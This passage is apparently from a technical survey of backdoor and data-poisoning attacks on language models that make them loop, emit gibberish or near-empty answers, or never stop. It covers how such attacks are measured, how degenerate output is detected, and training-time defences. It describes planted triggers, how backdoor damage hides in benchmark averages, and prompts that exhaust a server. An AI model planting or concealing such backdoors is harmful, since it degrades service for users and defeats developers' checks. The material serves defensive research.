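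The set-up may explain part of the effect. The models received the short openings as bare text to continue, without the formatting that normally marks a user's message, and an instruction-tuned model may be less likely to end an answer when the input contains no question. Phi-3-mini reached the cap in only 1.7% of trials when the short openings were added to the end of ordinary instructions.

The benchmark shows that a prompt can stop a clean model from ending its answer, but not that the model loops. The results for the trained attacker include only answer length, and the paper's one sample answer, a long ramble about open-source software and communism, has little exact repetition.

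### Loops and needless reflection

Other attacks prolong a model's reasoning without necessarily making the text degenerate. A coherent but wasteful answer may still be correct, and a filter for repetition would miss it. Zhang and colleagues separate "excessive reflection", in which a model keeps reconsidering similar points to little purpose, from "persistent looping", in which it repeats identical content and never stops naturally. During excessive reflection, the model's attention to the prompt stayed fairly stable, whereas in a loop it drifted towards the recent output.

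In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for prompts that make commercial models reason at great length. With a few requests per minute, they cut a test server's throughput to as little as 1% of its original level. They measured success by output length, so an effective prompt could produce either kind of failure.

One can also turn into the other. The statement loops that Duan and colleagues studied began as repeated second thoughts, and some of the endless self-corrections in the Gemma models settled into a fixed phrase.

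### Loops as evidence of poisoning

A loop is stronger evidence of a planted trigger when a clean model would rarely loop on the same prompt. Suppose one model in 1,000 is poisoned with such a trigger, and a poisoned model always loops on the prompt in question. If a clean model loops on it 10% of the time, as the Gemma models did on long lists, a single loop raises the probability of poisoning from 0.1% to only about 1%. If a clean model loops 76% of the time, as the smallest DeepSeek model did at a temperature of zero, a loop barely raises the probability.

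The evidence is stronger where clean models rarely loop. In the new tests of the Gemma models, all 46 loops came from reworded versions of requests already known to cause them. None of the 128 answers to requests for the US states and the chemical elements looped. A loop on a short, easy question would therefore be more suspicious than one in the middle of a long list, especially if it recurred whenever the prompt contained a particular phrase.

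Even then, the cause could be the input. An altered photograph from the LingoLoop experiments makes a clean model fail repeatedly, while the original photograph does not, so the altered pixels can look like a trigger. If the investigator has a clean model, running the same input through it with the same settings would help show whether the input or the suspect model is at fault.

Decoding settings alone can degrade a clean model's output. When Lazaridis and colleagues applied a strong penalty for repeated tokens to the E4B model, 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the maximum length, and their syntax grew steadily worse. The penalty made a correct command less likely once it had appeared in the text, and the model began to produce made-up ones.

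## Measuring the damage on held-out tasks

A single failed answer can come from the input or the decoding settings as easily as from poison, so measuring a trigger's effect on a model takes many answers on many tasks. *Super-NaturalInstructions* introduced a test of whether a model can follow instructions for kinds of task it has never seen. Wan and colleagues used this test on poisoned models to measure whether a planted failure also appears on those tasks.

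### The test, step by step

1. The experimenters set aside 119 English-language tasks, which make up 12 whole categories, and train only on the other 756.
2. They train two models in the same way, one on clean data and one on data that includes poison examples.
3. They make a second copy of the test inputs, in which software replaces people's names with the trigger. The reference answers stay as they were.
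4. They run both models on both copies, using greedy decoding.
5. They score each answer by exact match or ROUGE-L, depending on the task, and average the scores.

The experimenters hold out whole categories of task, so any failure the trigger causes must have spread from other kinds of task. *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023) uses the same 119 tasks with the benchmark's standard 100 inputs each, which gives 11,900 answers per model. *Improving Cross-Task Generalization with Step-by-Step Instructions* (2023) notes that the tasks include both classification and free writing. Wan and colleagues don't explain what their software did with inputs that contained no names.

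Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so one attempt per input is enough. But it tests only the model's most likely answer, while most chatbots use sampling. For planted words, the choice hardly matters. In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 38.4% with greedy decoding and 38.9% with sampling. It could matter more for loops, which greedy decoding encourages, and for random text, which is more likely to appear with sampling.

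### Why the test needs four scores

Replacing names can make a reference answer wrong. Suppose a passage says that Marie Curie discovered radium, and the question asks who did. After the replacement, the passage credits James Bond, so a model that reads it correctly answers "James Bond". The reference is still "Marie Curie", and the answer scores zero. (A model that had perfectly learned to repeat the trigger would give the same answer, and on this altered passage it would be right.)

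Such mismatches help explain the clean model's own loss of 8.1 points. To separate this loss from the poison's effect, an experimenter needs scores for both models, each with and without the trigger. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Without trigger | With trigger | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 50 | 43 | 7 |
| Poisoned model | 51 | 21 | 30 |

If C stands for the clean model's score, P for the poisoned model's, and the subscripts 0 and 1 for inputs without and with the trigger, then

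net damage = (P₀ − P₁) − (C₀ − C₁) = 30 − 7 = 23 points

Any two of these scores would give a less reliable answer. Using only the poisoned model's scores gives 30 points of damage, but 7 of those come from the altered names. The two models' scores with the trigger differ by 22 points, which is close to the right answer here only because the models were about equally good without it. If the poisoned model were 10 points worse at everything, that comparison would wrongly include those 10 points in the trigger's damage.

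Subtraction also has a weakness. It assumes that the altered names lower both models' scores by the same number of points, but a model that has already collapsed on an input has no more points to lose there. If the poisoned model in the example gave only empty answers on the altered inputs, its drop would be 51 and the net damage 44, even though it had lost its entire score. A ratio avoids this problem. The poisoned model keeps 21/43, or 49%, of the clean model's score on the same altered inputs, so the poison destroyed about half of that score. Readers can calculate either figure if a study publishes all four scores.

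The clean model must also have had the same training as the poisoned one, apart from the poison. Souly and colleagues tested three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 school science questions from ARC-Easy. The original got 95% right, a version fine-tuned without poison got 50%, and one with 100 poison examples among its 1,000 training examples got 75%. The poisoned model therefore scored 25 points higher than its proper match, the version fine-tuned without poison, although comparing it with the original would suggest that the poison lowered accuracy by 20 points.

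Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model may have kept more of its abilities because its training data was more varied. *PoisonForge* compares benchmark scores with those of the original models, so the small differences it reports combine the effects of poisoning and ordinary fine-tuning.

### Ordinary benchmarks

Without the trigger, the poisoned T5 model scored about one point higher than the clean one (47.4 against 46.24). This difference is not evidence for or against poisoning, because the test never activates the poisoned behaviour.

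A few accidental triggers in the test data would barely change the model's average score. If the trigger occurred in one of every 10,000 inputs and the model scored zero on each input containing it, the average would fall by about 0.005 points from 47.4.

Later studies found the same pattern with other payloads. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. In *PoisonForge*, nearly half of 36 benchmark scores rose after poisoning, and the largest change was a gain of 3.4 points.

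Repeating a test can change a model's score by as much as poisoning does. When Souly and colleagues reran LogiQA, a set of logic questions, on the unpoisoned Pythia model, the model scored 1.5 points higher than its published result. The backdoored model scored 1.0 point lower than the unpoisoned model did in that rerun.

An average over several benchmarks can also hide a change in one of them. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models, with a matched clean model for each configuration. The backdoored models' average scores over four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models'. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10%. They fell when the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests and rose when it made the model hostile, either in tone or towards a named person. None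 of the backdoors produced degenerate output, so it is unknown whether a gibberish backdoor would have a similar effect.

### Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy

A model can lose substantial ability and still have perfect clean accuracy because, unlike a benchmark, clean accuracy can count a wrong answer as normal behaviour. The poisoned Llama model that fell to 75% on ARC-Easy had a clean accuracy of 100%, because it never complied with a harmful request unless the trigger was present. Clean accuracy is also less precise when the test is small. A model that fails on 3% of ordinary inputs has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 inputs in a test.

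Even the four-way comparison can't show that the model is responding to the trigger specifically. Hughes and colleagues tested a Qwen3-4B model backdoored to label harmful requests as safe when the trigger was present. When they replaced the trigger with random tokens, 97% of those tokens also changed the label. The model had become sensitive to almost any added token, but an experimenter who compared only inputs with and without the trigger would have reported a successful backdoor.

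Near-trigger accuracy covers this gap. The Llama model with perfect clean accuracy complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and behaved normally on 93% of those that contained a similar phrase. If the failures were independent, a tester who tried 30 such phrases would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one failure, but the tester would first have to know what the trigger looks like.

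The result also depends on which phrases are tested as near-triggers. Souly and colleagues used phrases that looked similar to the trigger, but a backdoor can also spread to phrases with a related meaning. One of the *ToxScreen* models was trained with various ways of referring to Joe Biden as triggers. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which were not training triggers, set off the payload in up to 97% of tests. Testing only misspellings of "Biden" would not have revealed this.

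Wan and colleagues did not measure near-trigger accuracy, so it is unknown whether "James Brown" or the name of another fictional spy would also break their models. A simple check would be to put a different name in the same places and rerun the poisoned model. Hu and colleagues ran a similar check on their agents, replacing the trigger with a neutral identifier and leaving the surrounding text unchanged. On these prompts and on the bare tasks, the agents produced the planted command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

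### How much training runs differ

When Wan and colleagues poisoned 18 tasks, the trigger lowered the average score by 8.0 points in one training run and 43.5 in another. The trigger lowered the clean model's score by almost exactly 8.0 points too, so the attack had no measurable effect in the first run. In the second run, the model lost nearly all of its performance.

A larger test would not have reduced this spread. With 11,900 answers, chance variation in the test inputs shifts the average by less than half a point. The differences must come from training, perhaps from the experimenters' random choice of which tasks to poison. A researcher who trained only one model could have measured its score very precisely and still reported either that poisoning 18 tasks is harmless or that it is devastating.

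An average over several runs can mislead too. If half of all runs failed, the mean drop would be about 26 points, which might not describe any actual model. A researcher who did three runs would get the same outcome in all of them a quarter of the time, and would then see no sign that outcomes vary. Publishing every run, or at least the range, is better.

With 36 poisoned tasks, the drops ranged only from 42.9 to 46.0 points. They may be this similar partly because a model that starts at about 47 points can't lose more than 47. Some of these models may have learned the behaviour much more firmly than others and still ended up with nearly the same score. The narrow range supports the claim that poisoning 36 tasks works consistently in this set-up, but it is weaker evidence that the attack would be equally consistent if a defence weakened it.

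Other studies have repeated their training when their budgets allowed. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama five times in each setting and reported the median. For the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, they did extra runs with 30 to 60 poison examples, where the results varied most. This is sensible on a limited budget, because an attack that always fails or always works needs fewer repetitions than one that works only sometimes.

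In *PoisonForge*, the choice of training examples usually made only a moderate difference to the attack's success rate. In one exception, where the payload was a particular person's name, the attack on Gemma-2-9B succeeded 63.7% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points across three runs.

Clean models also need repeated runs, because net damage depends on their scores. Hu and colleagues trained each main poisoned configuration three times but each unpoisoned baseline only once. Wan and colleagues give a range for the poisoned models but a single figure, 8.1, for the clean model's loss. An error of a few points in that figure would matter little against a drop of 43, but it could erase the small effect they found with two poisoned tasks, where the drop was 10.6.

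### Limits of task scores

A task score can't distinguish a wrong answer from a stray letter when both score zero, and averaging loses even more information. If the average score falls from 40 to 20, the model may have collapsed on half of the inputs and answered the rest normally, or it may have given slightly worse answers to all of them, in which case it might still be useful.

Chance performance also differs between tasks, so the same drop can mean different things in different categories. On yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, a model that always answers "yes" scores 50, and one that always produces a stray letter scores zero. On title writing, both would score close to zero. If a model was already guessing, its score has little room to fall. Hu and colleagues note that their models were near chance on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun interpretation, so that benchmark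 could hardly have shown any damage.

If the T5 models with 36 poisoned tasks started at about 47 points, the trigger cut their score to between one and five. Guessing labels would have scored higher, since guesses are often right on classification tasks. The models must therefore have failed to give a valid label most of the time, which fits their average answer length of two characters.

Very long answers cause a different problem, because neither ROUGE-L nor exact match shows that the model failed to stop. Suppose a model writes a perfect seven-word answer and then continues for another 993 words that don't improve the match. The usual version of ROUGE-L gives it 200 × 7 / 1,007, or 1.4 out of 100. The recall-only version gives it 100, and exact match gives it zero.

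Some benchmarks can't detect degenerate output even when the trigger is present. For HellaSwag and similar multiple-choice tests, the software usually compares the probabilities the model gives to ready-made endings, and the model writes nothing. A model that always ended its answer immediately could still rank the endings correctly. When Souly and colleagues had their Llama models write out answers, the fine-tuned models often explained an answer instead of giving its letter, which accounted for part of their low scores. A test that only compares probabilities would miss this fault.

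ROUGE-L agrees well with human ratings across many tasks, but that agreement was found with models that were attempting the task. It is no reason to expect the score to separate bad answers from degenerate ones.

The remedy is to report the rate of degenerate outputs beside the score for each task category, for both models and both sets of inputs. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two poisoned models each score 10 on title writing, but one has a degenerate-output rate of 0% and the other 75%. The first is writing fluent titles about the wrong subject, while the second is mostly producing unusable output.

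Each task category needs its own definition of a failed answer as well as its own failure rate, because a single letter is a failure when the task is to write a title but a normal answer to a multiple-choice question. Separate counts of empty answers, loops, random text and answers that reach the output cap would also help, but they require measures of the text itself.

Wan and colleagues did not report such rates, so a reader can't tell how many answers were empty or which categories had the most.

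### What studies from 2025 and 2026 measure

Later researchers have mostly used other tests. *PoisonForge* still draws on the same collection of tasks, as does *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), a method for finding which task an attacker has poisoned. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

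| Study | Held-out material | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, random text | 300 passages to continue | Rise in perplexity after the trigger |
| Hu and colleagues | About 1,000 prompts per test set, on subjects absent from the poison | Whether any of 32 attempts contains the planted command |
| *PoisonForge* | 10 inputs from each of 50 tasks | Whether the planted content appears |
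| *Localize-and-Detect* | 4,229 prompts from 141 free-writing tasks | Changes in next-token probabilities, and new text that recurs across answers |
| *ToxScreen*, harmful compliance | 100 prompts from each of three collections | A classifier's verdict on each answer |
| *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Text written without a prompt | Perplexity, alongside a separate attack success rate |

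Only the first of these six tests uses a degenerate payload, and it includes no ordinary tasks, so none of the six makes the four-way comparison of task scores with a degenerate payload. The first test can show that a model writes nonsense after the trigger, but not whether the model would also fail to translate or classify a text.

The other tests could miss degenerate output. *PoisonForge* counts a failure on a held-out task only if the planted content appears, so an answer that collapsed into a single letter would be counted as normal. This is plausible because the T5 models mostly broke down without repeating the phrase they had trained on. With ten inputs per task, the test would also give only a rough failure rate for each.

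Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare. If a model produces the payload in 1% of attempts on every prompt, a study that tries each prompt once reports 1%, while one that tries each prompt 32 times and counts any success reports about 28%. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* found few standard measures across tasks and fields, and proposed that researchers use several measures of clean performance instead of a single accuracy score.

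## Telling repetition and nonsense from normal text

To count degenerate outputs, an experimenter needs a rule that labels each output as normal or broken. The rule has to work without a reference answer, because most of the text a model produces doesn't have one. Several simple measures work this way, but each misses at least one kind of failure and can also flag normal text.

### Perplexity above and below normal

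Random text has a very high perplexity. Suppose a text consists of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000, and the judge model spreads its probability evenly over the same vocabulary. Every token then has a probability of 1/200,000, so the perplexity is 200,000. Any other judge model will give a higher perplexity on average, because it can raise the probability of some tokens only by lowering the probability of others that are just as likely to appear.

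Souly and colleagues made the nonsense in their poison documents this way, using a vocabulary of about that size. But the trigger raised the perplexity of their models' output by only a few hundred, so the output was evidently much less random than the poison.

A loop lowers perplexity. If each token in the loop has a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The clean answers in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* scored 3.90, so a filter that only looks for high perplexity would rate the loop as better than normal text. Adding a lower limit would catch the loop, but it would also flag correct output such as a recited famous speech or a count to 500, because those tokens are easy to predict too.

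Perplexity can also miss nonsense that fills only part of an answer. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens in which the first 900 are ordinary text with a perplexity of 10 and the last 100 are random:

perplexity = exp(0.9 × ln 10 + 0.1 × ln 200,000) ≈ 27

This score is well below the gibberish cutoff of 100. About 23% of the tokens would have to be random before the score passed 100. Scoring the answer in blocks of 100 tokens solves this problem, because the last block would score 200,000 by itself.

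Blocks don't help with near-empty answers. The perplexity of a one-token answer is 1/p, where p is the probability of that token. A stray "a" with a probability of 0.02 scores 50 and passes as normal, but with a probability of 0.005 it scores 200 and counts as gibberish. An empty answer has no score because the formula would divide by zero. Showing the judge the question helps a little, since "B" is a likely answer to a multiple-choice question and an unlikely title for a news story. But a correct one-word answer, such as a rare surname, can also be improbable.

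### Two thresholds that are not interchangeable

In their pretraining experiments, Zhang and colleagues classified individual responses using a perplexity cutoff of 100 under Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Souly and colleagues classified whole models, requiring an average perplexity increase of 50 over 300 passages. The invented cases in this table show how the two rules can give different results.

| Perplexity without the trigger | Perplexity with the trigger | Responses over 100 | Average rise |
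|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for every response | 80 for every response | 0% | 60 |
| 60 for every response | 105 for every response | 100% | 45 |
| 20 for every response | 20 for nine in ten, 1,000 for the rest | 10% | 98 |

In the first case, the attack succeeds by the second rule even though no response counts as gibberish. In the second case, every response is gibberish but the attack fails. In the third, the attack succeeds even though 90% of the responses are normal.

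The third case also depends on how the experimenter averages perplexity. Averaging the perplexities of the individual responses gives 118, which is the rise of 98. Pooling the tokens from all the responses and computing a single perplexity gives about 30, and the attack fails. The second study's phrase "average per-token perplexity" could describe either method.

A threshold also depends on the judge model. Suppose the text is a long string of random digits. A judge that reads digits one at a time can give each a probability of 1/10, for a perplexity of 10. A judge that reads them in groups of three has 1,000 possible groups, so the same text has a perplexity of 1,000. A cutoff of 100 would flag the string only under the second judge. An experimenter who changes the judge therefore has to set the threshold again, using normal text of the kind the models are supposed to write.

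These differences hardly affect either study's main findings, because the effects were so large. The choice of rule matters more for a weak attack, which might succeed under one rule and fail under the other.

### Unexpected characters and words

A cheaper test for random text is to count characters:

character share = characters from the expected alphabet / all characters

Random Unicode characters, which Zhang and colleagues used as their payload, come from all the world's writing systems, so the share that belongs in an English answer would be close to zero. Measuring this share works less well against random tokens, because many are ordinary words or parts of words. A dictionary check would catch the broken words but not a random series of real ones.

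Software that identifies languages can help, since it usually reports a confidence score, which should be low for random text. Both kinds of check need to know which language the user wanted. A correct translation into Greek contains almost no Latin letters, so a filter built for English would reject it. Loops pass all of these checks because the repeated words are usually real.

### Length and unfinished answers

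The most direct way to find near-empty answers is to check their length. A simple rule can flag any answer of one or two characters, but it would also flag correct short answers, such as "7" for a sum. Comparing each answer with the clean model's answer to the same question is safer. The "James Bond" models of Wan and colleagues clearly failed that comparison.

For very long answers, *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* divides the length by the model's context window, which is the longest text the model can handle:

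over-generation factor = tokens produced / context window

Phi-3-mini's context window is about 4,000 tokens, so its average output of 11,061 tokens under the trained attacker gives a factor of 2.70. The factor was at least 2 in 64.3% of trials. This measure suits small models with short windows, but newer models have much longer ones. GPT-4o's window is 128,000 tokens, so the endless answers that Gao and colleagues produced, at 16,384 tokens each, would have a factor of only 0.13.

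A simpler rule is to check whether the model produced the end-of-text token or reached the output cap, which the software running the model normally records. But neither outcome proves whether the answer is sound. Lazaridis and colleagues used a cap of 1,536 tokens when they asked Gemma 4 models for long lists. With thinking mode on, the unedited 26-billion-parameter model failed to finish 40 of 48 answers, but their detector found loops in only five. The E4B model with thinking off finished 47 of 48, although nine answers contained loops. At least eight of the answers with loops therefore ended normally, probably because the model had reached the last number on its list.

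An unfinished answer needs a second check, and a search for loops may not be enough. The same researchers read the 22 programs that E4B left unfinished under a strong repetition penalty and found at least 20 corrupted. A strict loop check had caught one of the 22, and a search for particular invented names caught another 15. With a milder penalty, only one program reached the cap, and its code was sound but had run out of space.

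### Counting repeated phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. One common measure of repetition is the share of n-grams that are different from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

If a model repeats a ten-token phrase until it has written 1,000 tokens, the text contains 998 three-token sequences but only ten different ones, so distinct-3, the fraction of sequences that are different, is about 0.01. Random text scores close to 1 because almost every sequence is different. Normal prose scores lower than random text because it reuses phrases such as "one of the". A low score can therefore identify loops, but a high score doesn't rule out nonsense. A model that counts upwards until it reaches its output limit can also score 1.

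The score for normal prose falls as a text gets longer, because phrases are more likely to recur in a long text. Scores can therefore be compared fairly only between passages of equal length.

A filter can flag any text in which one n-gram occurs too often. Fu and colleagues set the limit at five occurrences and tested the filter on 50 outputs produced from their altered photographs.

| Length of n-gram | Outputs caught |
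|---|---|
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 7 | 36% |

They conclude that no single length works against every loop. Many of the loops also seem to have been inexact. An exact loop repeats short and long phrases equally often, so the length of the n-gram would make little difference. In 16 of the 50 outputs, however, a phrase of three words (or tokens) occurred more than five times, but no phrase of seven did. One published example shows how this can happen. A model describing a traffic light kept listing the same two signs, with slightly different comments each time.

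Another 16 outputs escaped the filter even at length three. Some may have had cycles too long to reach the limit, since a cycle of more than about 170 tokens can't occur six times in an output that ends at 1,024 tokens. In another example, a model listed about 35 everyday objects and then started the same list again. The researchers did not run the filter on normal answers, so the test doesn't show how often it would flag them by mistake.

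Compression avoids the need to choose a phrase length:

compression ratio = size of the text / size of the compressed text

Programs such as gzip save space by replacing a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier copy. A thousand copies of "Hello " shrink from 6,000 bytes to less than 100, a compression ratio above 60. A few pages of English prose usually have a ratio between two and three. The long list of objects would also compress well, since gzip looks for repeats in about the last 32,000 bytes.

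Random text compresses badly, but its compression ratio is closer to that of normal text than the ratio of repetitive text is. A random lower-case letter carries log₂ 26, or 4.7, bits of information and is normally stored in 8 bits, so random letters can't have a ratio much above 8/4.7, or 1.7. A short passage of normal prose may score about the same, because it contains few repeated strings. The ratio is meaningless for a one-letter answer, because gzip adds a fixed amount of information to every file, and a stray "a" and a correct "B" both compress to 21 bytes.

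### Detecting an exact loop

The detector that Lazaridis and colleagues built for Gemma 4 looks for two patterns. The first is a block of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the output. If the output has N tokens and the block has p, the condition is

tᵢ = tᵢ₋ₚ for each of the last 2p tokens, for some p from 5 to 40

This rule also covers a single repeated token, since 15 copies make three identical blocks of five. The second pattern is four consecutive lines that are identical apart from list markers, capitalization and extra spaces. It catches a numbered list in which every entry is "Volans".

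The researchers compared the detector's decisions on 81 outputs with those of human reviewers, who did not know what the detector had decided. The first two human judgments agreed on 69 outputs, and a third settled the other 12. In the end, the reviewers classed 44 outputs as repetitive and 37 as not repetitive. The table compares the detector with one from Antidoom, the company Liquid AI's project to train models not to loop.

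| Detector | Repetitive outputs found, out of 44 | False alarms, out of 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Lazaridis and colleagues | 36 | 5 |
| Antidoom | 26 | 1 |

The first detector had a recall of 82% (36/44) and a precision of 88% (36/41). All eight of the outputs it missed contained long repeated passages that either exceeded 40 tokens or changed slightly each time. The sample was chosen to include many loops, so precision would probably be lower on ordinary outputs, where loops are rarer.

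Four of the five false alarms came from lines where a model checked its own work. The longer tests produced a similar error. Before listing the constellations, the 31-billion-parameter model noted in its reasoning that none began with W, X, Y or Z. These four notes were presumably identical without the initial letters, and the detector flagged eight complete answers as loops.

When the researchers ran both detectors on 400 outputs from another model, Qwen3.5-4B, the order was reversed, with Antidoom's detector flagging 181 and their own flagging 74. Nobody labelled these outputs by hand, so it is unclear which count is more accurate. Loop rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same detector.

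Neither detector can show that a model has recovered. After Qwen3.5-4B was trained with Antidoom's method, neither detector found a loop in its 400 answers, but 211 of them still did not end naturally.

A search for exact loops also misses most of the endless self-corrections of the larger Gemma models. With answers capped at about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the edited 31-billion-parameter model reached the cap in a recognised loop in 12 of 48 answers. In another 26, it was still correcting itself in new words at the cap. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang and colleagues recognise this state from the model's attention patterns, but someone with only the text would need a measure of meaning.

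### What a judge model can recognise

A judge model can provide such a measure. The experimenter gives it the question, the answer and a definition of each kind of failure, and asks it to choose a label. In the audit of 81 outputs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the reviewers' final verdict on 75. The detector built for Gemma agreed on 68, and Antidoom's detector on 62. The judge model's result is encouraging, but most of the outputs were lists, and nobody has run a similar test on random text or near-empty answers.

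Fu and colleagues' results look much worse. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 looping answers and four explanations to choose from: a fault inside the model, an attack in the user's text, an attack in the image, or not enough evidence to decide. Both judges chose the internal fault every time, even when the input included the altered photograph. The researchers count this as a complete failure of the defence.

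However, the judges already knew from the instructions that the answer was abnormal and repetitive, so the test measured whether they could identify the cause, not whether they would have noticed the loop. The text of a loop also contains little evidence about its cause, so a judge who saw only the text should have answered that there was not enough evidence.

Safety classifiers did no better on the same 50 answers. Two versions of GuardReasoner-VL rated them all harmless, and Llama Guard 3 Vision rated them all safe. These ratings were correct under the classifiers' criteria, which cover content such as violence and hate speech. Repeated mentions of a slice of bread don't meet those criteria, so a judge needs explicit instructions to look for broken text.

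A judge may also need information from outside the answer. A judge that sees only "a" can't tell whether the question was multiple choice, and one that sees a long article can't tell whether the model finished or the software cut it off.

### Normal text that looks degenerate

Many ordinary answers are repetitive. In one test, Lazaridis and colleagues asked for every episode of the series *The Wire*, with the season and episode number before each title. The first season has 13 episodes, so a correct answer contains the phrase "Season 1 Episode" 13 times. A filter that allows a three-word phrase to appear at most five times would flag this answer. The same limit on four-word phrases would let it pass, because the episode number makes each phrase different.

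Whether a poem or song passes these checks depends on where its lines repeat. A villanelle, a 19-line poem, has two refrains that each occur four times, but they are spread through the poem, so it passes both the phrase filter and the rule about four matching lines in a row. A song that ends with the same line four times in a row fails the line rule, as does a table with four identical rows.

Computer code often ends with several closing brackets, each on its own line and indented by a different amount. Once the software normalizes the whitespace, four such lines are identical. A long program also has to repeat the same commands many times, which lowers its share of distinct n-grams.

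Perplexity produces another kind of false alarm when text is random by design, as a good password is. A password made of digits and uppercase and lowercase letters has 62 possible characters at each position. If the judge splits it into two-character tokens, each token has 3,844 possibilities, and the password's perplexity would be at least several thousand on average.

A perplexity threshold set on English text could be too strict for one language and too lenient for another. A judge trained on little Welsh will assign low probabilities to correct Welsh, which raises the perplexity. But the judge's vocabulary may also split Welsh words into many small pieces, and the later pieces of a word are often easy to predict, which lowers the perplexity.

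Sometimes repetition can't be told from normal text without the request. If a user asks for a word 500 times, a correct answer looks exactly like a loop. A better check compares the number of repetitions with the number requested.

Experimenters who have a clean model can avoid many of these errors by giving it the same prompts as the model being tested and comparing how often a measure flags each model's answers. A list of episodes or a block of code should cause about as many false alarms for one model as for the other, so most of them cancel out. This works for rates over many answers, but it can't settle whether a particular answer is broken.

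### Which measures detect which failures

The table shows what each measure can detect on its own. If an answer that never stops is also random or repetitive, the measures for those failures apply to it too.

| Measure | Random text | Loop | Near-empty answer | Non-stopping answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High perplexity | Yes, if enough of the text is random | No | Unreliable | Only if random |
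| Low perplexity | No | Yes, but also flags recited text | Unreliable | Only if repetitive |
| Length or reaching the cap | No | Only if the loop reaches the cap | Yes, if short answers are unusual for the task | Yes, but also flags long normal answers |
| Share of distinct n-grams | No, scores as highly varied | Yes | No | Only if repetitive |
| Compression ratio | Weakly | Yes, including long cycles | No | Only if repetitive |
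| Exact-period detection | No | Yes, if the block is short and exact | No | Only if it ends in an exact loop |
| Character or language check | Yes for random characters, weakly for random words | No | No | Only if random |
| Judge model | Probably, but untested | Yes, with clear definitions | Probably, if it sees the question | Only if it knows how the answer ended |

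## Screening training data and limiting training

Before training a model, developers can use the measures that recognise loops and nonsense to screen the training data, even if they don't know the trigger. But poison examples don't always resemble the failures they cause, as the stray letters from the "James Bond" models showed.

Wan and colleagues tested a filter that doesn't depend on what the payload looks like, and two ways of limiting training. They tested all three defences on their sentiment attack but not on the attack that causes degenerate output, so it is unknown how well their figures apply to that attack.

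### Removing the examples a model predicts worst

A model's loss on a training example is high when the model assigns a low probability to the given answer. Models usually assign lower probabilities to wrong answers than to right ones, at least early in training. Wan and colleagues therefore trained a 3-billion-parameter model for two epochs (two passes through the data) on a set that included 100 wrongly labelled poison examples. They measured the loss on every example and removed those with the highest loss.

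Removing 6.3% of the training data eliminated half the poison. After retraining on the rest, the model misclassified 35.2% of the test texts that contained the trigger, compared with 92.8% without the defence. Its accuracy on ordinary validation data fell by 3.0 points.

Most of the examples removed were clean. The training set had ten datasets with about 500 examples each, so 6.3% is about 315 examples, of which 50 were poison. Removing 315 examples at random would have caught only about six poison examples. Clean examples with high loss are often difficult or unusual ones that the model could have learned from, so removing them probably explains the lost accuracy.

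The attack's examples were also easier to filter out because they label clearly negative texts as positive, which almost guarantees a high loss. An attacker who expected this filter could choose milder texts, but each one would have less effect on the model.

### When to measure the loss

The filter's performance depended heavily on how long the model had trained before Wan and colleagues measured the loss.

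| Training before measuring the loss | Share of data removed to eliminate half the poison |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Two epochs | 6.3% |
| Six epochs | 53.2% |

Before instruction tuning, the model's loss is high on most answers, so the poisoned examples don't stand out. After two epochs, the model has learned much of the ordinary data but little of the poison. After six, it has learned the poison too, and the examples with the highest loss are mostly difficult clean ones. The filter then does slightly worse than deleting half the data at random, which would remove half the poison.

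A developer who doesn't know which examples are poison can't tell which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, separates them best from clean data. The developer could add some harmless poison examples and choose the checkpoint that ranks them highest. Zhang and colleagues propose similarly that developers plant harmless backdoors during pretraining to learn when attacks work and to test detection methods. The planted examples would be reliable only if the model learned them about as quickly as the attacker's.

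### Stopping early and learning more slowly

If a model learns poisoned data later than ordinary data, a developer can also stop training before it learns the attack. Another option is to lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. Wan and colleagues reduced it from 0.00001 to 0.000001 and kept the usual ten epochs.

| Defence | Texts with the trigger misclassified | Accuracy lost, in points |
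|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – |
| Removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss | 35.2% | 3.0 |
| Stopping after two epochs | 21.4% | 4.5 |
| Lowering the learning rate | 29.9% | 8.0 |

Early stopping was better than the lower learning rate on both measures. Some of the remaining errors may not be caused by poison, since a model with so little training will mislabel some texts anyway. Wan and colleagues point out that developers won't know whether anyone has attacked them, so they would have to accept the loss of accuracy as a precaution.

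Other experiments suggest that limiting the number of epochs does not by itself protect a model. Souly and colleagues planted their harmful-compliance backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in a single epoch. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained for one epoch, and their attacks succeeded between 80% and 99% of the time when no defense was used. Souly and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high as the T5 experiments did, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues started with one 20 times as high. The number of epochs is therefore not very informative without the learning rate. The model matters too, because the larger T5 models needed fewer epochs to learn the poison.

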